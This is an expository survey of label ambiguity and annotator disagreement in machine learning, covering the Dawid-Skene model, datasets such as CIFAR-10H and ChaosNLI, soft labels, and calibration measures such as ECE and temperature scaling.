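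Each model's text contained between one and 50 invented words of one kind. When the invented words replaced every occurrence of the original words, the models became better at predicting the next piece of text. As with merging "laptop" and "notebook", this is partly because there were fewer different words to choose from. The invented words also consist of several pieces, and the later pieces may be easy to predict from the first. When the invented words replaced only half the occurrences, overall accuracy did not change significantly. Passages with an ambiguous word were harder to predict than passages without one, but passages with an over-general word were not.

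Regneri and colleagues then examined the internal states of the models that had seen both the invented and the original words. They tested whether changing the ending of a sentence such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" to "like the other marmalade" moved the model's internal state towards its state for a sentence about marmalade alone. The new ending caused this shift for the ambiguous words, mostly in the middle layers, but not for the over-general words, so "papango" stayed a word for either fruit even when the sentence named one of them.

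One explanation is that a model resolves a meaning only when the difference affects what comes next. But Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have had little room to shift, because mangoes and papayas appear in such similar sentences that their representations were probably close already. Some of their "over-general" words are also odd examples, such as "dryet" for both "dry" and "wet", and "thinick" for both "thick" and "thin". The two words in each pair appear in similar places in a recipe, but a cook needs to know which one applies, so similar use is a poor guide to whether a distinction can safely stay unresolved.

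### Several labels for each training picture

All these experiments remove information from the labels or add noise. In *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) tried to put missing information back by relabeling all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures without human annotators.

The method first finds regions that look like objects, using a network trained on pictures without labels. It then uses an older set of automatic labels to select the regions that match each picture's original label. A small classifier is trained only on those regions, because training on every region would teach it to apply the original label to the background too. The classifier then names the object in every region, and the picture gets all of these names, each with a confidence score, plus its original label. Counting only names with a score above 50%, 20.5% of the pictures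 have two or more labels.

The table compares networks trained on the original labels with networks trained from scratch on the new ones. ViT networks are vision transformers, a newer design than ResNet. COCO is a separate collection of photographs that each show several objects, and its score measures how well a network ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

| Network | ImageNet, original labels | ImageNet, ReaL labels | COCO, after further training |
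|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 → 78.7 | 84.1 → 85.6 | 77.0 → 78.9 |
| ViT-small | 81.4 → 82.0 | 87.0 → 88.1 | 79.1 → 83.3 |
| ViT-base | 83.7 → 83.4 | 88.2 → 88.8 | 83.0 → 84.7 |
| ViT-large | 84.6 → 84.3 | 88.6 → 89.3 | 84.8 → 86.4 |

The two larger transformers got slightly worse at matching the original labels but better at naming something in the picture. This may be because training on one label per picture teaches a network which object is usually labeled in ImageNet, and the new labels reduce that effect. But the drops are only 0.3 points, and Chen, Harun and Kanan suggest instead that the larger networks may need different settings or longer training.

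The extra labels may not account for all of the gains. They came from networks that had already learned a great deal elsewhere, and some of that knowledge could have passed to the new networks along with the labels. An earlier method called ReLabel uses a strong classifier to give each crop of a picture one soft label, without listing the objects. A ResNet-50 trained that way scored 85.0% on the ReaL labels, achieving more than half of the improvement. The gains over the original labels were larger on pictures with several objects than on pictures with one, which is the clearest sign that the lists themselves help.

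The new labels also inherit the flaws of the class list. The supplement to *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* reports that one reviewer checked 250 validation pictures. In pictures where the method had added labels to the ReaL ones, 26% of the additions were wrong, mostly because the object belonged to no ImageNet class and the classifier had chosen the nearest one. The method also gives each region only one label, so a portable computer labeled "notebook" is not also labeled "laptop". Adding the missing label, based on how often the ReaL labels included both, raised ReaL accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Labeling every object solves the problem of crowded pictures, but someone still has to decide how the class list should handle two names for one object.

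### What the output leaves out

A network trained on a label that merges airplanes and dogs gives both the same answer, even if its last layer separates them well. When the merged classes look this different, a developer who later needs to tell them apart may be able to do so with a small classifier and a few labels, without retraining the whole network. This is much less likely to work for bicycles and motorcycles, or for lemons and limes, because training on the shared label does little to teach the network the difference.

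Recovery also depends on knowing what to look for. Yang and colleagues knew that each merged class had two parts and could check their clusters against the original labels. Clusters of ImageNet's "weasel" pictures might correspond to species, to summer and winter coats, or to zoos and forests. They could help the designers see these options, but the designers would still have to choose among them.

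Most of these experiments used small networks and tiny pictures, and the language models had only six layers, so the exact numbers may not hold for much larger systems. Random labels also differ from the arbitrary labels in real datasets. They are unrelated to what the picture shows, so a network has to memorise them, and different networks will disagree about new pictures. ImageNet's wrong labels often follow visible patterns, as with kayaks labelled "canoe", so different networks can learn the same mistake.

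## Is annotator disagreement noise, and does training on it help?

When two annotators label the same item differently, nobody knows whether one made a mistake or both had good reasons, whereas an experimenter who shuffles labels knows which ones are wrong. If the item has one true label, a developer should treat the annotators' labels as evidence and combine them into the best guess. If both answers are reasonable, the model may need to learn how the annotators split.

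### One true label, reported with error

The classic method for recovering a single true label comes from work on medical records. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

This is possible because the annotators' agreement with each other reveals how reliable they are. Suppose assistants A, B and C sort many photographs into lemons and limes. Half the photographs show each fruit, each assistant is equally accurate on both, and their mistakes are independent. A agrees with B on 59% of the photographs and with C on 59%, but B and C agree on only 52%. Two assistants who are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

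$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1) .$$

The three pairs give products of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives $(2a-1)^2 = 0.81$ for A. If the assistants do better than guessing, A is right 95% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time.

These rates can overturn a majority. If A calls a photograph a lime and the other two call it a lemon, the probability that it shows a lime is

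$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 89\% .$$

The full model gives each annotator a table of error rates, so it can represent someone who often mistakes limes for lemons but never the reverse. Programmers still use it, for example through Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a routine for combining crowd workers' answers. The routine alternates between estimating the true labels from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those labels.

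The method works well for slips, but it can't represent two people who are both right under different definitions, so it treats one of them as mistaken. Suppose three people say whether photographs of weasels, minks and rabbits show a weasel. Two use the broad American sense and always count minks, and the third uses the narrow British sense and never does. The model can fit these answers perfectly by taking the broad sense as correct and assigning the third person a high rate of missed weasels. With two British speakers and one American, it would take the narrow sense as correct and count the American's answers about minks as errors.

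### Asking annotators for their reasons

Aroyo and Welty's objection to majority labels comes from a different tradition, which treats much disagreement as information. In 2022, Barbara Plank named disagreement that is not simply error "human label variation". Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read one sentence and decide whether a second is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

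In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 people judge each of nearly 500 sentence pairs on a graded scale. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, write that the disagreements were reproducible. The splits were therefore not accidents of a small sample. They could still be errors, because a trick question that fools 30% of one group will fool about 30% of the next.

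To separate the two, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) created *VariErr NLI*, the dataset that Chew and colleagues later analysed. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and gave reasons for their labels. In a second round, they judged everyone's reasons without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their own reason.

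In one item, annotators read that a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether inserts can cost as much as \$5. One annotator chose entailment and gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". In the second round, all four annotators rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it.

Annotators did not stand by 221 of their 1,933 label–reason pairs, and these affected 37.6% of the items. Removing these pairs eliminated only 129 of the 878 distinct labels, because another annotator had often given the same label for a reason they did stand by. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Requiring at least two of the other three annotators to accept a reason instead lowered the average to 1.28.

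These results partly support both views. Errors were common, and many had looked like legitimate variation, but much disagreement remained after everyone had reconsidered. The procedure may misjudge some cases in either direction. Annotators saw the other reasons while judging their own, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake, and others may have defended one. The items were also difficult, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew them from a collection that other researchers had chosen for disagreement.

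Their data also show that a label's unpopularity is weak evidence against it. Each sentence pair already had votes from 100 crowd workers. Of the 100 labels with the fewest crowd votes, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. For each of the other 65, the people who had given the label still stood by at least one of their reasons for it.

Chew and colleagues used the second-round judgements to test whether disagreement depends on the annotators or the items. Judges differed in strictness about as much as items differed in difficulty, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97. Certain pairs of people also accepted each other's reasoning more or less often than their general habits would predict (0.48). They conclude that a separate truth for each annotator describes this task better than one shared truth. They call this evidence, not proof, since two people may accept each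 other's reasoning because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same training examples.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that a classifier could identify which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even with the influence of the sentences being labelled partly removed. From an average of 50 annotations, it was right 96% of the time. The annotators therefore have stable habits, but some of these are only habits of writing. One wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most modal words, such as "may". The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the annotators have different concepts of entailment.

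### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Four annotators are too few to estimate precisely how a whole population would split. Researchers who need such estimates mostly rely on two larger datasets.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-10H, a collection of 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. Each of 2,571 participants sorted 200 pictures into the ten classes, and the researchers excluded 14 who failed checks with obvious pictures. Every picture received between 47 and 63 judgements, averaging 51. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree more. Most of the ten classes are easy to tell apart in a sharp photograph, so much of the disagreement is about what a blurry picture shows.

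ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each of 4,645 items. Nie and colleagues took 3,113 of these from two older collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI, choosing only pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. The other 1,532 are the full development set (examples held out for checking models while researchers build them) for a related task, in which people choose the likelier explanation of what happened in a short story. Because they were studying disagreement, the researchers could not use agreement between workers to check quality. They instead mixed in items on which more than 95% of people agree and blocked workers who got too many of these wrong.

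Some items split the annotators evenly. One describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the annotators had to judge whether it follows that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. Other items had a clear answer that emerged only when more people voted. Three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that this doesn't follow.

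The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These were the hardest items in their development sets, so the rates don't apply to language data in general. The changed items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, although nobody relabelled the easier items. Even when five people agree on a label, fifty may not. In a pilot study of 100 SNLI items on which all five had agreed, new votes still had an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the contested SNLI items.

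Workers who felt uncertain were told to choose the best category anyway, so even a hundred votes don't show how sure each person was.

### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

The first large test of soft labels on CIFAR-10H looked encouraging. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network, once on the original labels and once on the distributions of human labels. Training on the human distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on related but unfamiliar objects, such as zebras in place of horses.

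In this comparison, collecting fifty votes for a picture gives it a soft label, but it can also correct an original label that was wrong. Some of the gain could therefore have come from fixing mistakes, which a new majority label would do just as well.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two effects, using images of single digits from two datasets. MNIST contains real handwriting, and its labels record the digit each person meant to write. Ambiguous-MNIST contains artificial digits that a neural network made by blending two digits, and its labels come from another model's predictions.

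Each of the 480 recruited annotators saw about 70 images and, for every image, answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Asking about each digit separately avoids a known problem with tick-all-that-apply questions, where people tend to stop at the first plausible answer. Anyone who failed one of three attention checks was excluded, and each image ended up with an average of six annotators.

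Pavlovic and colleagues made each soft label by turning each person's answers into probabilities and averaging them. One version counted "unsure" half as much as "yes", so someone who answered "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 contributed two-thirds to 1 and one-third to 7. The other version counted the two answers equally.

The annotators were unanimous on 60% of the MNIST images but only 19% of the artificial images in Ambiguous-MNIST. The digit they chose most often differed from the original label for about 3% of MNIST images and 33% of Ambiguous-MNIST images, whose labels came from a model.

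The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, with six runs of each. Moving from original to majority labels shows the effect of correcting the labels, and moving from majority to soft labels shows the effect of keeping the annotators' disagreement. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with accuracy measured against the new majority labels. "Disputed" images are those on which the annotators were not unanimous.

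| Dataset and network | Correction, unanimous images | Correction, disputed images | Soft labels, unanimous images | Soft labels, disputed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | −0.9 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| MNIST, LeNet | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, one hidden layer | +14.0 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, two hidden layers | +9.0 | +0.7 | +7.1 | +6.3 |
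| Ambiguous-MNIST, LeNet | +14.8 | +4.4 | +4.0 | +4.4 |

Correcting the labels made little difference on MNIST, as one would expect when only 3% of them changed. Soft labels helped in every row, although for MNIST only the gains of the two stronger networks on disputed images were statistically significant. On the artificial digits, correcting the labels produced the largest gains, and soft labels added another 4 to 7 points.

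A unanimous image has the same target under majority and soft labels, so the gains on unanimous images must come from training on the disputed ones. Perhaps a network learns what sevens look like more accurately when it isn't trained to classify an unclear shape as definitely a 7.

The separation is cleaner for MNIST than for Ambiguous-MNIST. The original targets for Ambiguous-MNIST's artificial digits were already distributions, so correcting them also replaced soft labels with single ones, and the "correction" figures combine a benefit from better labels with possible harm from discarding the distributions.

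Soft labels changed the predicted probabilities more than they changed accuracy. For LeNet on disputed MNIST images, the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft ones.

The choice of test labels could reverse the result. When the researchers scored LeNet on disputed artificial digits against the original labels, the version trained on those labels was 88.0% accurate and the version trained on soft labels was 59.4% accurate. Against the human majority, the first version scored 56.3% and the second 65.1%. Each version was more accurate on test labels produced by the same process as its training labels.

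*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on more realistic material. The researchers kept large pretrained networks fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Both kinds of label came from the same votes, so correction can't explain the differences.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority → soft | KL divergence, majority → soft |
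|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10H, mostly disputed pictures | about 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |
| Politeness of messages | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |

Accuracy improved on ChaosNLI and did not change beyond run-to-run variation on the other two datasets. Predictions moved closer to the distribution of annotators' labels on all three. Singh and colleagues put the average reduction in divergence at 32%, but by their figures the reductions are 13%, 32% and 16%, which average about 20%.

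They argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. The experiment can't establish that, because it measures success by closeness to the same distribution. Someone who believes each item has a single true label would expect the same reduction. The votes are also only a sample. If 60% of a population would call a message polite, the share among seven annotators has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hundred.

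The practical case for soft labels is still good. Where several people have already labelled each item, training on their votes requires no extra labelling and rarely seems to hurt accuracy. Six votes were enough to help with digits, but the networks were tiny, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same gains for medical images or ordinary photographs.

### Predicting individual annotators

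A soft label pools all annotators' answers. A model can instead learn how each annotator labels and predict their answers separately. Learning with Disagreements, a series of public competitions, tested both approaches in 2025. One task was to predict the distribution of answers to each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the four datasets, which contain ratings of sarcasm, judgements of irony in nine languages, ratings of how closely two questions match, and the first-round labels from *VariErr NLI*.

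Of the fifteen teams that took part, the three best overall at predicting distributions all predicted the individual annotators first and then combined the results. The winning system, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit in its prompt, then asked for that person's answer to a new item. Those earlier answers produced large gains, while age, gender and other demographic details added almost nothing. Adding annotators' nationality and ethnicity did improve a smaller model from another team, perhaps because it had less direct information about their habits.

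Individual annotators' answers remained hard to predict where there were many annotators. The irony dataset had 506, and Opt-ICL predicted 28.9% of their answers wrong. Always predicting the most common answer would have got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. On the *VariErr NLI* labels, which came from four annotators, the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. But that system also used the annotators' explanations, and an annotator who writes that "the maximum cost is not given" has almost certainly chosen neutral.

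Chen and colleagues trained language models to imitate individual annotators' labels and explanations. They first trained a separate add-on to the model for each annotator, then trained it to prefer that annotator's answer over someone else's answer to the same item. For the *VariErr NLI* data, the two answers had the same label, so the model had to learn how the person reasoned or wrote. The method worked better than describing the annotator in a prompt.

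Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show whether these methods can predict the judgements of a new annotator, which a deployed system would usually need to do.

### Can language models predict human disagreement?

Few datasets have many votes per item, so a language model that could predict how annotators would split would save a lot of money. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking a model what share of annotators would say "yes" worked much better than asking it ten times for the most likely human answer and counting the replies.

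They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which learned to work through long problems by training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The hardest test used items on which a third to half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The table shows the gap between the predicted and actual share of "yes" answers on these items, averaged over the five datasets and five model sizes.

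| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, answering directly | 26.0 points | 24.3 points |
| Chat model, told to reason first | 21.1 points | 23.8 points |
| Reasoning model | 24.6 points | 26.4 points |

Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps chat models predict disagreement, but that the reasoning models' special training makes them worse at it. The averages support the first claim more clearly than the second, at least when the models were given no examples. Reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned, but without examples they did slightly better than chat models that answered directly. In a sample of 40 items, the researchers found that the reasoning models usually treated the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account.

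None of these results is good. The true share on every item in this test is between a third and two-thirds, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 16.7 points. A small model that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels was off by 15.6 points on average, which may mean only that it had learned to give cautious answers.

More recent models have similar trouble. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models each label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The models' answers varied only slightly more on comments where people disagreed, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.24. An older and much smaller model, trained on human labels from the same collection, reached 0.47. The language models did best on emotions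 that have obvious words, such as gratitude, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as realisation.

Repeated sampling may understate how well these models can predict disagreement, since it was the weaker method in Ni and colleagues' tests. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. For now, developers have good reason to find out where people disagree by asking them.

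### Whose use of the categories?

A perfect soft label would give the exact share of a population that would choose each category under particular instructions. For politeness, this may be close to the intended concept, because a message that nearly everyone finds rude is rude in any sense that matters to a moderator. But someone has to choose the population, and Singh and colleagues cite evidence that annotators' demographics affect their judgements of politeness, so a different group could produce a different "correct" distribution.

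For handwriting, the intended concept may be what the writer meant rather than what most readers see. Pavlovic and colleagues describe a person who tries to write a 7 but draws a shape that most people read as a 1. Relabelling changes the majority label to 1, but a machine that sorts letters should still send this one to number 7, where the writer wanted it to go. Ideally, the machine would output the probability that someone who draws such a shape means a 7. Readers' votes estimate this probability only if readers choose 7 for that shape as often as writers mean it.

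Anyone training on the sarcasm dataset from the 2025 competition faces the same choice. The people who wrote the replies rated how sarcastic they had meant to be, and readers rated how sarcastic the replies sounded, on the same six-point scale. A program that warns writers that a message may cause offence should be trained on the readers' ratings, while one that helps readers understand what a friend meant should be trained on the writers' ratings.

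Even the best estimate of how people commonly use "weasel" may be the wrong training target. If 60% of annotators count minks as weasels but a zoo wants the narrow sense, which excludes them, a thousand more votes would not help. They would only make the model's estimate of that 60% more precise.

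## Can a model be calibrated when classes overlap?

If 60% of annotators count minks as weasels, a model trained on their individual labels should give "weasel" a probability of about 60%. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct, just as it should rain on 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. We can check for rain with a gauge, but someone has to choose which label counts as correct for a mink, and whether 60% is accurate depends on that choice. The usual choice is the majority label.

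### Measuring and correcting confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

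Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. A bin that holds a tenth of the predictions, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70%, adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the total. ECE doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) explains that ECE is the calibration error of a simpler problem in which the top guess is either right or wrong.

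Modern networks are often overconfident. The most common remedy is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2017. It divides all of a trained network's raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

With two classes and a score gap of 5, the network's confidence is 99.3%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 92.4%, while a temperature below 1 would raise it. The ranking of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a calibration set, a set of labelled examples the network did not train on.

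### A perfect model with a large error

Suppose again that 60% of annotators call portable computers laptops and 40% call them notebooks, and that a model gives exactly these probabilities for every picture. Its top guess is always "laptop", with 60% confidence. Its ECE depends on who supplies the correct answers.

| Label that counts as correct | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator's choice | 60.0% | 60% | 0 |
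| Majority of 11 annotators | 75.3% | 60% | 0.153 |
| Majority of a very large group | close to 100% | 60% | close to 0.4 |

The last figure would fall to zero only if the model assigned "laptop" a probability of 100%, and its output would then no longer show that four in ten people use the other word.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the requirement that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly how people would label each item. An oracle that knows how the votes split on every item meets this requirement. Its top guess always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever anyone disagreed. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts the whole difference as error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives a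 three-label example in which people split 62/25/13 and a model that gives the leading label exactly 62% counts as underconfident.

An ECE of 0.4 is fair if the question is which word most people use, because the model should then answer "laptop" with near certainty, not 60% confidence. But 60% is the right confidence for predicting which word the next person will use. If a developer calibrates a model for the majority's choice, a user may mistake its 99% confidence for the chance that another person would agree.

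Baan and colleagues tested their argument on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, where each sentence pair has 100 votes. They compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned on SNLI's ordinary labels. They measured the distance between a model's probabilities and the vote shares as half the sum of the absolute differences, so a prediction of 0.9/0.1 for a 60/40 split is off by 0.3.

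| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority labels | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

By ECE, the perfect oracle is the worst of the three and the scaled RoBERTa is the best. But scaling barely moved RoBERTa's probabilities towards the votes. (The oracle's ECE also shows how contested these items are, since it implies that the most popular label got 75% of the votes on average.)

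Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, on the test items, which gave temperature scaling its best chance of a low ECE. Scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly perfect ones. RoBERTa was too certain on average before scaling and too uncertain afterwards. A single temperature can't correct a model that is too sure about some items and not sure enough about others.

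Even with the right labels, ECE can miss such errors because it averages over items. Suppose annotators all agree on half the pictures and split 60/40 on the rest, and a model always has 80% confidence in the more popular label. A random annotator's label matches the model's top guess 80% of the time, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model's confidence is 20 points too low on the clear pictures and 20 points too high on the others. Baan and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes on each item, which requires many votes per item.

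Tao and colleagues compute ECE as usual, but against labels drawn at random from each item's annotator distribution, and average the results over 100 draws. They also report the squared distance between the model's predictions and the annotators' vote shares, and the two measures can rank methods differently. On CIFAR-10H, one of their corrections adjusted only the confidence in the top class. It gave the lowest ECE of any method for their ResNet-50 network (0.72%), but its squared error was slightly worse than that of ordinary temperature scaling (0.115 against 0.112).

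### Why majority labels make the temperature too low

Suppose a network has a score gap of 5 on every picture in the collection where half the pictures are clear and half are disputed, always in favour of the more popular label. If the calibration labels come from random annotators, 80% of them match the top guess. The best temperature is then about 3.6, which reduces the gap to $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ and the confidence from 99.3% to 80%.

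With majority labels, the top guess is right every time. The loss on each picture is $\ln(1 + e^{-5/T})$, which keeps falling as $T$ falls, so fitting the temperature pushes it towards zero and the confidence towards 100%. In a real calibration set, the network's mistakes keep the temperature from reaching zero, because high confidence in a wrong answer produces a large loss, but the disputed items still lower the fitted temperature.

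This holds quite generally. Write $\pi_{ik}$ for the share of annotators who choose class $k$ for item $i$, and $y_i$ for the majority label. Subtracting one cross-entropy from the other gives

$$L_{\text{annotators}}(T) = L_{\text{majority}}(T) + \frac{A}{T}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_k \pi_{ik}\,(z_{i,y_i} - z_{ik}) .$$

The number $A$ is positive if the network scores majority labels higher, on average, than the labels that other annotators chose. When $A$ is positive, the extra term $A/T$ shrinks as the temperature rises, so the loss on annotators' labels always reaches its minimum at a higher temperature than the loss on majority labels.

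Tao and colleagues prove a narrower version of this. They consider a group of items with the same majority label, which a share $q$ of annotators would choose. They assume that the network's confidence in that label is above $q$ on every item, but by the formula above, the temperature errs in the same direction even without that assumption. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the annotator distributions.

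One experiment illustrates the problem with three clusters of artificial points on a plane. Annotators all agree on the labels in the left and right clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of labels belong to one class and 30% to another, so the majority label is always the same. A small network was trained on the majority labels, and its outputs were then scaled using more majority labels. Scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased its ECE against annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, had nearly the same effect.

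If the clusters are equally large, a network with 100% confidence everywhere would be off by 30 points on a third of the data, for an error of 10%. The network's error after scaling was almost the same. The fitted temperature of 0.62 made the network more confident in the middle cluster, where it should have become less confident.

A second proposition states that the error of a model calibrated on majority labels grows with annotators' disagreement. It assumes that the model is about equally confident on clear and disputed items, and that the share of annotators who choose the majority label falls as disagreement rises. If confidence stays near 100%, the result follows almost directly from these assumptions, because the gap between confidence and the majority's share widens as that share falls. The result can fail at lower confidence. A model with 90% confidence is ten points off on a unanimous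 item and exactly right on one that splits 90/10.

Tao and colleagues add that the result is even stronger if models are less confident on disputed items. That seems backwards, because lower confidence on those items would bring the model closer to the annotators. However, the error rose steadily with disagreement in the three combinations of dataset and network that they plotted.

### What helps on real data

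The simplest remedy is to fit the temperature to annotators' individual labels. One randomly chosen annotator's label per item is enough. A single label is a poor estimate of how people would split on that item, but only one number is being estimated, from thousands of items. On CIFAR-10H, single labels gave a temperature of 3.17, compared with 3.18 for the full distributions. With full distributions, a few hundred images were enough, while adding more images with majority labels did not help.

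Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible remedy, replaces the temperature with a matrix of weights and an offset for each class. It can learn, for example, that a high score for "laptop" should also raise the probability of "notebook". The table shows the ECE against annotators' labels for the two datasets with real votes.

| Dataset and network | No correction | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, one annotator per item | Dirichlet, majority labels | Dirichlet, annotator distributions |
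|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.45% | 4.46% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.81% | 4.70% | 0.72% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 2.82% | 11.55% | 2.57% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.20% | 12.69% | 3.19% |

With majority labels, the flexible method did slightly worse than a single temperature, so the labels, not the method, were the limiting factor. Temperature scaling on majority labels still helped in every row and on two sets of skin images, and did harm only in the artificial example. It helped the real networks because, unlike the artificial one, they started out badly overconfident even about the majority's choice, and majority labels are good enough to detect that.

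*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people find online bullying, also found majority labels more useful than the three-cluster example suggests. Five annotators labeled each comment, and the model's squared error against their label shares was initially 0.294. A correction fitted to majority labels alone reduced the error to 0.164, and one that also used the label shares reduced it only slightly more, to 0.144.

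Tao and colleagues also offer a method for teams that have kept only majority labels. It takes the network's average uncertainty about the majority label, spreads that much probability evenly over all classes, and fits the temperature to the softened labels. On ChaosNLI, this cut RoBERTa-Large's ECE from 10.55% to 4.16%. But the method uses no information about annotators, so it works only where the network's uncertainty happens to roughly match the disagreement among people. For one network on skin images, it chose a temperature of 3.98 when the best was 2.68, and reduced the ECE only from 17.04% to 15.49%. On CIFAR-10H, softening the labels by a fixed amount gave a worse ECE than ordinary temperature scaling.

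The results on skin images are weaker evidence because the annotators were simulated. Tao and colleagues generated the labels from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, so the simulated annotators disagreed about a clear melanoma in the same way as about a doubtful one. This pattern should be unusually easy to learn for corrections that work class by class.

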